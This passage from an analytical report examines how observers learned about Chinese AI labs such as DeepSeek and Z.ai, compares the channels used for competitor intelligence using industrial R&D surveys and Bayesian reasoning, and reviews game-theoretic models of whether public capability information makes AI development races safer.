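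| Late 2024 | Chip analysts | DeepSeek had upwards of 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation | Unconfirmed, and often misread |
| 26–27 December 2024 | Papers and open weights | V3's abilities, chips and training cost | Accurate within its stated limits; many readers ignored the limits |
| Late January 2025 | General American press | Profiles of DeepSeek and its founder | Months behind the newsletters |

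The last entry reflects coverage such as Fortune (2025), which wrote on 29 January that Liang had been relatively unknown until the week before. By then SemiAnalysis had been writing about his company for more than eight months.

### How capable the models were

Much of the argument in January failed to separate claims about what DeepSeek's models could do, what they had cost to train, and which chips the company had used. The claims about capability were the easiest to check, because anyone with suitable hardware could run the models. On 29 January, Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) quoted Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asking whether DeepSeek was really as powerful as it said. By then, R1 had been available for nine days and V3 for a month.

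DeepSeek's models were as strong as their benchmark scores suggested, but the choice of comparisons flattered them. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) pointed out that V3's rival GPT-4o was already seven months old. They added that the R1 paper omitted some benchmarks on which R1 did not lead, and that OpenAI had already shown results for o3, a much stronger model. A month before R1, Google had released a reasoning model that was about as good, but it got little notice. In May 2025 Recorded Future estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind.

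### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek's cost figure was for V3, not R1. The company calculated it by multiplying the hours its chips had run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage of training V3 | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
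| Later training, including on R1's reasoning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The company said in the same passage that the figure excluded earlier research and trial runs. The figure also leaves out salaries, the cost of buying the chips and, as American agencies later objected, the cost of distilled data.

An outsider can check the hours with a standard approximation, which treats each active parameter as needing about six operations per token:

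operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time, and DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations. Spread over the claimed 2,664,000 chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. An H800 can do almost 1,000 trillion at standard precision and twice that at the lower precision DeepSeek used for much of the work, so the claim is within the chip's limits. Outsiders can confirm the model's size from the open weights, but they have only DeepSeek's word for the amount of training text.

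*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reached a similar result with a more detailed formula, which predicts 2.5 million chip hours. Its predicted cost is only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper computing. Epoch AI also found it implausible that DeepSeek had misreported the cost, as some suspected.

The error was therefore mostly in how people used the number. They compared the rental cost of one successful training run with American companies' total spending on data centres, staff and failed experiments. On 31 January, four days after Nvidia's shares fell, Patel and colleagues published the best-known correction in a specialist newsletter. They estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over the company's history, and put the total cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion. For a fairer comparison, they noted that Anthropic had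 spent tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A careful reader of DeepSeek's own report could have avoided the mistake a month earlier.

The correction caused new confusion when TechSpot presented the $1.6 billion as the "true costs", in contrast to the $5.576 million, which it wrongly attributed to R1. The larger figure is for buying 50,000 chips and their servers, while the smaller is for renting the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used to train V3. If the larger figure is right, each chip cost an average of $32,000 including servers, and buying 2,048 of them would have cost about $65 million. DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 until September 2025, when its paper in *Nature* put the extra training on top of V3 at $294,000.

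Even the true saving was partly predictable. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 4 each year, or 10 according to Dario Amodei. At those rates, it would have fallen by a factor of 2.4 to 4.2 in the seven and a half months between GPT-4o and V3. DeepSeek did well to achieve the saving first, but some lab was likely to do so soon.

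### Which chips DeepSeek used

DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s. These chips calculate as fast as Nvidia's H100 but exchange data more slowly. CSET considered it entirely plausible that the company had bought them legally before the October 2023 ban. V3 is therefore weak evidence that export controls had failed.

The size of DeepSeek's total chip stock is much less certain. Patel estimated that the company had about 50,000 Hopper chips, but in January the figure circulated as 50,000 H100s. He broke it down as about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, with the rest apparently H20s, a slower version that Nvidia could still sell to China. H100s had never been legal to export there, so DeepSeek must have smuggled any that it held in China.

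ChinaTalk's introduction described 50,000 Hoppers as "orders of magnitude" more computing power than High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s. If 30,000 of them were H20s, which do only about 15% as many operations per second as an H100, the Hoppers would have about eight times the computing power of the A100s.

CSET, ChinaTalk and TechSpot all relied on Patel or his firm for their estimates of DeepSeek's chip stock, so they offered only one independent estimate. DeepSeek's disclosure covered a single training run, and export rules show which chips it could buy legally, not how many it had.

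### Missing information or ignored information

Patel and colleagues blamed inattention, writing that they had long considered DeepSeek extremely talented but that the wider American public had not cared. The timing of the market's reaction supports them, since investors reacted to V3's training cost a month after DeepSeek published it. S&P Global credits R1 and the popularity of DeepSeek's phone app with making investors notice what V3 had already shown.

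Many readers also assumed that Chinese labs could only follow. Liang said in his July interview that V2 had surprised Silicon Valley because a Chinese company had joined as an innovator. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's translation admitted predicting in October 2023 that China would lag for a while, partly because of its strict regulation of models. OpenAI's error about which lab would catch up suggests well-informed insiders shared the assumption.

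Some information was missing. The November preview showed that DeepSeek had a reasoning model, but outsiders learned the training method only when the company published it with R1. Investors also could not learn from any channel whether cheaper training would reduce or increase demand for chips, because that required a forecast about the whole industry, which even complete knowledge of DeepSeek's internal work would not have provided.

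The early signs also look clearer in hindsight than they were. In May 2024 Patel and Nishball gave DeepSeek one short section of an article about OpenAI's competitors. They also repeated a rumour that a Google model called Gemini 2 Ultra would beat GPT-4 Turbo in every way. Google never released a model with that name, but readers at the time had to guess which of the two stories mattered.

Inattention explains the surprise at V3's abilities and cost better than secrecy does, since the information was public and largely correct. Both help explain the surprise at R1, because the full evidence had been public for only a week before the crash.

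### The claim of an intelligence failure

The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* argues that American intelligence agencies probably missed the significance of DeepSeek's work. Its main evidence is that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. It concludes that the agencies had not gone beyond initial research to warn policymakers, but concedes that outsiders can't be sure because so much of the agencies' work is classified.

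The article also lists signs that analysts could have followed, but some are weak. It cites DeepSeek's 1,950-square-metre office and a Hangzhou scheme, worth up to about $34 million a year, that helps model developers pay for computing. Plenty of companies had offices that size, and Recorded Future counts 302 generative AI services registered in China by January 2025. The V2 paper was a much better reason to single out DeepSeek.

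Officials' surprise is only moderate evidence that nobody warned them. Donald Trump took office the day DeepSeek released R1, so many of his staff had been in their jobs for a week when markets fell. Others may not have read a warning, or may have hidden that they received one. Suppose the agencies were equally likely to have given a clear warning or not, and that officials would say they were surprised 90% of the time without a warning and 50% of the time with one. Their surprise would then raise the probability of no warning from 50% to 64%.

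Warner's question is somewhat stronger evidence because his committee oversees the intelligence agencies and he had served on it for years. But he was speaking to reporters, so he could not have repeated a secret assessment.

An agency could have failed to notice DeepSeek, noticed it but misjudged it, or judged it correctly and failed to get anyone's attention. Pentagon staff used its chatbot, which is weak evidence against the first possibility but has no bearing on the other two. The Cipher Brief proposes more spending on economic and technological intelligence. It also proposes looser rules on contacting American companies, because analysts faced heavy paperwork before they could speak to the people best able to explain a paper such as V2's. For DeepSeek, easier contact with companies would probably have helped more than additional spies.

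### GLM-5.2 in June 2026

Seventeen months after R1, another Chinese release tested whether outsiders had become better at judging Chinese models. Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to its subscribers on 13 June 2026 and released the weights three days later. Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*, reported that no earlier Chinese model had reached the global top three on a major benchmark. (Zhipu is Z.ai's other name.)

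Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, published *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) the day after the weights were released. It scored GLM-5.2 at 51 on its combined index, 11 points above the model's same-size predecessor and 7 above the next-best open models. CAISI's assessment followed on 17 July, according to NIST (2026). CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek's models had come more than eight months after R1's release.

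The size of the lead was also closer to expectations. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* compared the model with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released 204 days earlier. That gap of just under seven months was within the six to nine months that many observers already assumed. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that former White House AI adviser David Sacks had given the same range that month.

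Even so, GLM-5.2 surprised people who follow the field closely. Interconnects had expected the American lead to grow as American labs added computing power, and its author had assumed from the model's name that it was a minor update. In May, *DeepSeek Is Running Three AI Races at Once* (Thorbecke, 2026) had said that the gap was widening and that markets had barely reacted to DeepSeek V4. But CAISI's estimate of the lag fell from eight months for V4 to six for GLM-5.2. Forecasters who had watched DeepSeek most closely missed this advance by another Chinese lab. OpenAI had made a similar mistake in 2024, when it was focused on the wrong country.

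Some prominent judgements were still imprecise. Chen and Soni, reporting for Reuters in July, quoted Sacks calling GLM-5.2 as good as the "currently available" models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Readers could easily miss that this wording excluded Anthropic's stronger Fable and Mythos models, which Washington was then restricting. The restrictions also increased demand for the Chinese model, so its popularity is a poor guide to its quality.

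Mowshowitz, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, thought GLM-5.2 was probably closer to the frontier than R1 had been. Yet the reaction was milder, and one analyst told Reuters that it was a DeepSeek moment mainly for developers. Better assessment may be part of the reason, but investors were also less likely to be surprised, because by 2026 few still assumed that Chinese labs were far behind. GLM-5.2 also had no hit phone app or startling cost figure. Z.ai has not disclosed what it spent, so outsiders know less about the model's cost than they knew about V3's.

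Observers still disagree about what Chinese labs have not released. In May 2025 The Washington Times quoted Michael Kuiken, a member of a congressional commission on China, as saying that Americans should always assume China's best is "behind the curtain". Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios in June 2026 that China might well have very good private models. Neither man offered evidence of a particular model. Several Chinese labs told Interconnects that they used to upload a model's weights within hours of finishing training, though the delay had since grown. If that is right, tests of newly released Chinese models used to give a nearly current picture of the labs' best work but now give an older one.

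## The channels compared for fidelity, cost and speed

The table below rates the five channels. "Measured" means someone has counted or tested what is being rated, "cases" means the rating generalises from known episodes, and "judgement" means the rating rests on reasoning alone.

| Channel | Fidelity | Cost | Speed | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | High for designs, files and model weights (cases); lower for plans (judgement) | High, including prison and sanctions (cases) | Hours with continuing access (judgement); over a year for some stolen files (cases) | The material is out of date, or the thief can't interpret it |
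| Formal sharing | High if the recipient tests the model itself (cases); uncertain for an ally's report (judgement) | Medium: promises, concessions and information in return (cases) | Before release, under testing agreements (cases) | The holder chooses what to share and can stop |
| Press and outside analysts | Fairly high for data centres, mixed for unreleased models (cases) | Low (judgement) | Sometimes months before a release (cases) | Each retelling drops caveats or exaggerates |
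| Published research and released models | High for released models, though the choice of tests matters (measured) | Low, often a few dollars per test (measured) | Days to weeks after release (measured), plus however long the lab held the model back (cases) | Outsiders see nothing of internal models |
| Informal contact | Uneven (judgement) | Low in money, but people expect information in return (cases) | Possibly days (judgement) | One rumour comes back through several people |

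The ratings for published research and released models are the most reliable, because testers publish dates, prices and scores. The ratings for espionage are based only on discovered operations, so competent spies may do better than the ratings in the table. The ratings for informal contact are the least reliable, because nobody seems to have kept a systematic record of which rumours about AI labs turned out to be true.

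### What companies said about learning from competitors

Economists have been asking companies how they learn about competitors since the 1980s. The main surveys don't cover AI labs, but they compare several channels by asking the same people the same question about each.

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly their secrets got out. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and they generally knew in detail how it worked within about a year of its development. The second period starts later, so the figures don't show that techniques leak faster than plans.

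In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987), Levin, Klevorick, Nelson and Winter asked senior research managers to rate seven ways of learning about a competitor's technology, from 1 ("not at all effective") to 7 ("very effective"). They received answers from 650 managers in 130 lines of business. They asked each manager what was typical of the industry, so that nobody had to reveal their own firm's practices.

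| Way of learning | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Doing independent research | 5.00 | 4.76 |
| Taking the product apart (reverse engineering) | 4.83 | 4.07 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.62 | 4.58 |
| Hiring the competitor's researchers | 4.08 | 4.02 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Patent documents | 4.01 | 3.88 |
| Talking to the competitor's employees | 3.64 | 3.64 |

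The standard errors are 0.05 to 0.07 points, so for new products the order of hiring, publications and patents could easily be due to chance. The low average for conversation is statistically reliable, but scores differed widely between industries. When Levin and colleagues grouped industries by their answers about new processes, hiring scored 5.1 and conversation 4.8 in one group of 43 industries, the two highest scores of any method. In the largest group, of 68 industries, conversation scored only 3.2.

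In 1994, Wesley Cohen of Carnegie Mellon University led a follow-up, which some researchers called "Yale II", to an earlier survey run from Yale (National Academies, *Innovation Surveys*). According to Cohen and Walsh's *R&D Spillovers, Appropriability and R&D Intensity* (2000), the heads of 1,489 American industrial research units rated ten sources of information about other firms' research. They rated how much each source had contributed to a major project they had recently finished, on a four-point scale from "not important" to "very important".

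Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) put comparable questions to Japanese firms, and its *イノベーションの専有可能性と技術機会* compares 593 of them with 826 of the American firms. The next table gives the share of firms that rated each of the five leading sources at one of the top two points on the scale.

| Source of information about rivals | American firms | Japanese firms |
|---|---|---|
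| Publications and reports | 61.8% | 64.7% |
| Informal exchange | 51.3% | 57.4% |
| Patents | 49.1% | 85.4% |
| Public conferences and meetings | 45.6% | 52.1% |
| Rivals' products | 45.4% | 55.4% |

Informal contact came last in the first survey but second among American firms in the follow-up. Differences in wording probably explain much of the change, though managers may also have changed their habits. Levin and colleagues asked about conversations with employees of the innovating firm, while the follow-up asked about "informal exchange", which can also include a chat with a supplier or a former colleague. The first survey also asked how well a method worked in general, whereas the second asked what had helped with a particular project. A source can be unreliable on average and still supply the one fact a project needed. This is plausible because, according to von Hippel, much engineering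 know-how is so specialised that nobody publishes it, so an engineer has to work it out or ask someone who already knows.

Patents ranked first among the channels in Japan by a wide margin. *R&D Spillovers, Patents and the Incentives to Innovate in Japan and the United States* (Cohen, Goto and colleagues, 2002) concluded that patents spread more information among rivals in Japan than in the United States. At the time, Japan published patent applications, while the United States kept them secret until it granted the patent. Changing disclosure rules can therefore alter which channel is best.

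American firms mostly used information about rivals to decide what to work on. According to NISTEP, about 40% said it had suggested a new project in the previous three years, but only a little over 10% said it had helped them complete an existing one. In Japan, about half of firms reported each use. The American pattern would make sense if firms usually learned that a competitor had achieved something but not how.

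### What carries over to AI

Competitors can buy a firm's product and take it apart, but the firm can keep its manufacturing process inside the factory. That is probably why reverse engineering scored 0.76 points higher for products than for processes. Likewise, outsiders can test a released AI model, but they mostly can't see the method used to train it.

The top score for independent research also makes sense for AI. A lab that has tried to train reasoning models knows which problems a rival must have solved, and can tell whether a rumoured solution is plausible. One manager told Levin and colleagues that working out what a competitor had done could also help a firm's research in areas where it wasn't copying anyone. But this method suits labs with plenty of computing power. A government can hire people with the right experience, but it can't easily repeat a large training run to check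 a claim.

Learning how something works is also different from being able to copy it. Levin and colleagues surveyed managers about duplicating a major unpatented product. In 105 of the 127 industries with answers on cost, the typical manager thought it would cost more than half as much as the original research. In 89 of 129 industries, the typical estimate of the time needed was one to three years. Adams and colleagues cite an earlier study, co-written by Mansfield, that found imitation cost about two-thirds as much as innovation. AI labs can copy a published method much faster when the experiment is small, as the reproduction of R1's main result for about $30 showed, but they may still need months to make it work in a full-sized model.

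Mansfield's times don't apply to AI labs. If a factory product takes three years to develop, a competitor that hears of the decision after 15 months still has 21 months to prepare. If an AI lab goes from decision to release in nine months, the same delay leaves a competitor no warning. Shlegeris's rough estimate that a lab's private information was worth about 2.5 months' advance notice is a better guide. With the earlier figure of 0.7 months for each month's unpredictable progress, a delay of 2.5 months adds a typical error of about 1.1 months, compared with 2.4 to 3.0 months for Mansfield's delays of 12 to 18 months.

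The stage at which firms learn of a rival's innovation may apply to AI labs better than the delay in months. According to NISTEP, only 15.6% of American firms had learned of a rival's major innovation by the time it was in the research stage, compared with 43.9% of Japanese firms. The other American firms found out during development or when the product or process was introduced. An AI lab can likewise expect to hear about most of its rivals' advances only when they are already preparing a model for use.

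Firms also learned about distant competitors less often. About 69% of American firms obtained technical information about North American competitors at least once a month, but only 26.5% did so about Japanese ones. Among Japanese firms, 38.3% obtained such information about North American competitors that often. NISTEP suggests that differences in technological strength and the language barrier explain the imbalance between the two countries. American labs watching Chinese ones may have a similar disadvantage, since Chinese researchers are more likely to read English than American researchers are to read Chinese, though Chinese-born researchers at American labs reduce the problem.

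The surveys omit several of the channels in the first table. Managers could not choose theft, newspapers or a briefing from an intelligence service, and few would have admitted to theft even if they could. The scores also measure how useful a channel was for learning about technology, so a high score for publications does not mean that they revealed how far ahead a competitor was or what it would do next.

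Licensing, which scored well in the first survey, has no close equivalent among the leading American labs, which sell the use of their models but not the methods behind them. Hiring probably matters more in AI than the averages suggest. Japanese firms rated recently hired technical staff as their least important source, with 10.5% choosing the top two points on the scale. But in a 1988–89 survey of engineers cited by NISTEP, only 5.8% in Japan had ever changed employers, compared with 38.2% in the United States. AI researchers in California change jobs often and have no non-compete agreements to stop them, so their labs are probably more like the 43 industries in which hiring and conversation came first.

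Greater secrecy should make all the legal channels less informative. Cohen and Walsh compared 54 industries and found that a smaller share of firms got project ideas from rivals where secrecy protected innovations well. The average share was 43%, and in one version of their analysis it was about 8 percentage points lower in an industry one standard deviation above the average for secrecy. Secrecy worked less well where firms learned a lot from new recruits. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 54 industries and several causes that affect one another, but its direction was the same under all three of their statistical methods.

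The ways companies learn about competitors can also change over time. Nagata, Goto and Ohnishi repeated the Japanese survey in 2020 and reported the results in *Changing Appropriability Conditions and Technological Opportunities of Innovation in Japan* (2022). The share of firms that had got an idea for a new project from information about competitors had fallen from 45.7% in 1994 to 18.7%. The researchers suspect that Japanese companies watch one another less than they used to, and that a stricter trade-secrets law in 2015 may have made their engineers more guarded. AI labs still watch one another, as MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model showed. But a ranking of channels from 1987 or 1994 is at best a starting point for judging what works in 2026.

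### Matching the channel to the question

An observer that wants to know what a released model can do should test it, because spying would cost more and reveal less. For the other questions, the most useful channel often gives only part of the answer. The choices in this table are judgements based on the cases in earlier sections.

| Question about a rival | Where to start | How to check | What usually remains unknown |
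|---|---|---|---|
| What can its released models do? | Tests on the observer's own problems | Results from an independent institute | What the rival can get from the same model with far more computing power |
| What can its internal models do? | Test access by agreement, or else press reports and contacts | Secret intelligence, or the model itself once released | Whether there is a newer model that nobody mentioned |
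| Which techniques does it use? | Papers, open weights and the observer's own experiments | Advice from people with relevant experience, within the law | The data, and the methods that failed |
| What resources does it have? | Satellite images, permits and chip sales | Company filings and suppliers | How the rival divides its chips between training and customers |
| What does it intend? | Public statements, job advertisements and contracts | Private talks, secret intelligence and later conduct | Whether the plan will change |

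Legal channels are weakest on a lab's internal capability, and espionage can add the most there. A government with a spy at a foreign lab should therefore use the spy to find out whether the lab has finished training a stronger model, who is using it and for what, rather than to collect benchmark scores that the lab will publish next month.

A rival's intentions are harder to learn, even for a spy, because plans can change. A stolen schedule may accurately describe what managers planned in March and be wrong by May. Actions that are expensive to reverse, such as building a data centre, are better evidence of intentions than a public promise or a private memo, but they reveal only the rival's general direction.

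### Matching the channel to the observer

A leading lab mainly needs to know how quickly others are catching up. If its closest followers release their models' weights, it can measure most of the gap cheaply and legally. It has little need for their techniques, though some may be useful, as American researchers found with ideas in DeepSeek's V2. It also has to watch labs it doesn't yet take seriously, which OpenAI failed to do before R1.

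A trailing lab has more use for techniques. It should read widely, run its own experiments and hire people whose skills it lacks. Stolen designs may help it too, as they helped East German industries that were already close to the Western technological frontier, but stealing them carries much greater legal and political risks than reading papers. The trailing lab also knows from the leader's products that certain results are possible, an advantage the leader lacks. It needs accurate information about the leader's internal models mainly to decide which of those results are worth pursuing and which the leader has already moved past.

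A major power can use all five channels. It has spies, allies, testing institutes and laws that can compel its own companies to answer questions. But it lacks enough people who understand the answers. An experienced AI researcher who can read both the secret reports and the public papers may be more useful to it than another source.

A small state usually can't place spies in several foreign labs, and an ally may share only its conclusions. It can still test open-weight models almost as well as a major power can. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, so an institute can run the model on a few large servers. The small state could specialise in one kind of test, such as attacks on the software its own power grid uses, and trade the results for information it can't collect. It learns little about closed internal models from these tests. When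 an ally briefs it on those models, it should ask whether the ally's view and the newspaper reports that seem to confirm it come from the same source.

### When a second report helps

In the earlier example, a report from a careful source, with a likelihood ratio of 6, raised the probability that a rival had a much stronger internal model from 20% to 60%. Suppose a second source, with a ratio of 3, says the same. If the two sources' errors are independent, the observer multiplies the prior odds by both ratios:

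0.25 × 6 × 3 = 4.5

Odds of 4.5 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 82%. If the second source only repeated the first, the probability stays at 60%, however confident the second source sounds.

Most real cases fall between these two. Suppose the second source, when working independently, reports such a model 60% of the time if it exists and 20% of the time if it doesn't. The observer thinks it is equally likely that the source worked independently and that it copied the first report, in which case it would have agreed whether or not the claim was true. The source then agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. The ratio of these probabilities falls from 3 to 1.33 and the final probability is 67%, so the even chance of copying removes about two-thirds of the gain from an independent second report.

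If the second source looked independently and found no sign of a hidden model, its likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5, and the observer's estimate would fall from 60% to 43%. But the observer has to know that the source looked, because a journalist who never asked about the model provides no evidence by failing to mention it.

Sources that observe a rival in different ways are more likely to be independent. An employee's account of a large training run and a satellite image of new cooling equipment could both be wrong, but probably not for the same reason. Three newsletters that estimate how many chips a company has may all have used the same analyst's figure, as happened with DeepSeek.

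Estimates of a quantity also improve when an observer combines them. If two independent estimates describe the rival on the same date and have variances v₁ and v₂, and the observer gives more weight to the more precise one, then

combined variance = 1 / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

In the earlier example, a precise nine-month-old report and a rough two-week-old report left typical errors of about 2.3 and 2.1 months of progress when used alone. To combine them, the observer first brings the old report forward by 8.5 months, to the date of the new one, which raises its variance to 1 + 8.5 × 0.49, or about 5.2. The new report's variance is 4. The formula gives a combined variance of about 2.25, and the two weeks since the new report add another 0.25. The typical error is then about 1.6 months, lower than with either report alone.

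The new report gets about 56% of the weight. If the rival is 7 months behind according to the new report and 4 months behind according to the updated old one, the best estimate is about 5.7 months. Averaging would not reduce any error that the two reports share. If both testers used benchmarks that overstate the rival's abilities, for example, the combined estimate would understate how far behind it is.

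### Using cheap and costly channels together

A lab or government can use a cheap channel to find out where an expensive one is worth using. Suppose a government thinks that 20 out of 100 foreign AI projects are hiding an important advance, and that a $2 million secret investigation would reveal whether a given project is one of them. Investigating projects at random would cost an average of $10 million for each advance found.

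Analysts could first read the projects' papers, job advertisements and permits. If they flag 60% of the projects that have an advance and 20% of those that don't, they will flag 12 projects with an advance and 16 without one. Investigating those 28 projects would cost $56 million and find 12 advances, or about $4.7 million per advance.

But the government would systematically miss the other eight advances, which would come from projects that publish little, hire quietly or work in a language its analysts read badly. If it investigated a random 18 of the 72 projects that nobody flagged, it would find two more advances on average. These would be expensive, at $18 million each, but finding them would also show how much the analysts were overlooking. The observers who followed DeepSeek closely and then underestimated GLM-5.2 would have benefited from a similar check, such as routinely testing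 every new Chinese model.

Labs and governments can also use a costly channel to check how reliable a cheap one is. Someone with good access to a rival, such as a spy or an outside assessor, can find out which earlier rumours were true. METR's access to Anthropic's internal data made it possible to check the public record in this way.

A few checks are not enough to calibrate a source. Suppose a newsletter reported a hidden model on two of 10 occasions when the rival had none. The best estimate of its false-alarm rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. If the newsletter reports 60% of real hidden models, its likelihood ratio could be anywhere from barely above 1 to about 24. With 8 false alarms in 40 cases, the range would narrow to about 1.7 to 6.6. Few observers will ever have 40 well-documented cases for one source, so they have to treat most likelihood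 ratios as rough guesses and check whether their decision would change if the guess were wrong.

Cheap public sources can also protect expensive secret ones. A government that restricts chip exports because of a secret report may reveal that it has a source. If it can point to a published paper or a satellite image that supports the same decision, the rival has less reason to look for a spy. The government still needs to keep an internal record of which evidence persuaded it, or its analysts may later mistake the public justification for independent confirmation of the secret report.

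## Whether better information makes the race safer

A lab that knows how far along its rivals are can avoid rushing to beat a threat that doesn't exist. But it may also learn that a rival is close behind and cut its safety testing to stay ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a mathematical model of AI developers who can gain speed by taking less care. In the model, when developers badly want to avoid losing to one another, disaster can be more likely if everyone's capability is public than if each developer knows only its own.

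An earlier model of the race assumes that whoever performs best is certain to win. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager added luck and found that public knowledge then often makes the race safer.

### Close rivals and distant ones

In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states race to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a fixed capability x and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a state down, so

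performance = x − s

The winner puts the technology to use, and s is the probability that it does so without a disaster. A state's chance of winning depends on its lead in performance and on m, the decisiveness of the race:

probability of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead in performance))

A performance lead of 0.3 wins 57% of the time if m is 1 and 95% of the time if m is 10.

Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − η, where η measures enmity, or how much a state minds losing. Suppose η is 0.9 and two equally capable states both choose full safety. Each has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. If one state cuts its safety to 0.7, it gains a performance lead of 0.3. When m is 1, its expected payoff falls to about 0.44, because it has accepted a 30% risk of disaster if it wins in return for only a slightly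 better chance of winning. When m is 10, the same lead makes winning much more likely, and its expected payoff rises to about 0.67.

The other state can do the same. When both know they are tied, the equations give each a safety level of 2 / (m × η), or full safety if that figure is above 1. The chance of disaster is then 78% if m is 10 and zero if m is below about 2.2.

A large gap removes most of this pressure. Take the extreme case that Armstrong and colleagues studied, in which the better performer always wins, and give the leader a capability advantage of 0.45. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the laggard could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.15. It would do so, since a 15% chance of a safe victory is worth 0.15 and letting the leader win is worth only 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. If the leader chooses 0.5, the laggard gains nothing by overtaking. The leader therefore settles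 on

leader's safety = capability gap / η

A gap of 0.9 or more allows full safety. If each state knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of x / (1 + η), up to a maximum of 1. A strong state can then be careful, because it will probably win anyway. The table applies both rules with η at 0.9.

| Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own | Risk of disaster if both are public |
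|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 47% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 47% | 89% |
| 2.9 | 2.8 | 0% | 89% |

Public information helps the first pair and endangers the other two. Which effect is larger on average depends partly on how widely capabilities vary. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average risk in this extreme case is 63% with public information and 65% with private information. If the range is 0 to 3, the risk is 27% with public information and 13% with private information. In the wider range, most winners are strong enough to be careful when they can't see their rival, but some pairs are still nearly level.

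The effect of public information also depends on how much luck decides the race. With capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and η at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is the riskier condition only if m is above about 6. At that level, a competitor with a performance lead of 0.3 wins 86% of the time. In less decisive races, cutting corners improves the odds of winning so little that even close rivals who can see each other's capabilities stay fairly careful.

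They expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much extra effort would help. By 1942 American planners could forecast the remaining work quite well. Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Labs have often overtaken one another, which suggests that a small lead has not been decisive so far. A small lead could become decisive if the leader's models greatly speed up its own research. Public knowledge of capabilities may therefore be safer now than it will be near the end of the race.

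### Examples from past races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical cases, including the Cold War missile race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but he offered no proof. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles of its own. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviets had four long-range missiles, while the United States had 40. By the model's logic, verified figures would have calmed the race.

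The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had the opposite effect. The Soviets were only slightly ahead, and their public demonstration led the Americans to speed up a neglected programme and launch their own satellite within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without setting off a race with its neighbours. Most states without nuclear weapons know how far behind they are and have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

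These cases show how the mechanism could work, but they don't test it, because the researchers chose them to fit it. South Africa's neighbours, for example, would have been unlikely to build a bomb even if they had known about its programme.

The Manhattan Project fits less well. Fear of a German bomb drove many of its scientists. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known the Germans would fail. But when American investigators concluded in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, the project carried on at full speed. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for that reason. By then the government had other reasons to want the weapon, including the war with Japan, so learning that its rival was far behind changed very little.

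### Learning that a rival has stopped

States in these models choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other, whereas labs can watch their rivals and react. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask what makes coordination hard.

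In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit grows with its own technology and shrinks as its rival's improves. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may end both firms' profits forever. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning money from what they have built. If each can see immediately when the other stops, they don't race beyond the point where the risk outweighs the extra profit, because either one can stop there, confident that the other will follow.

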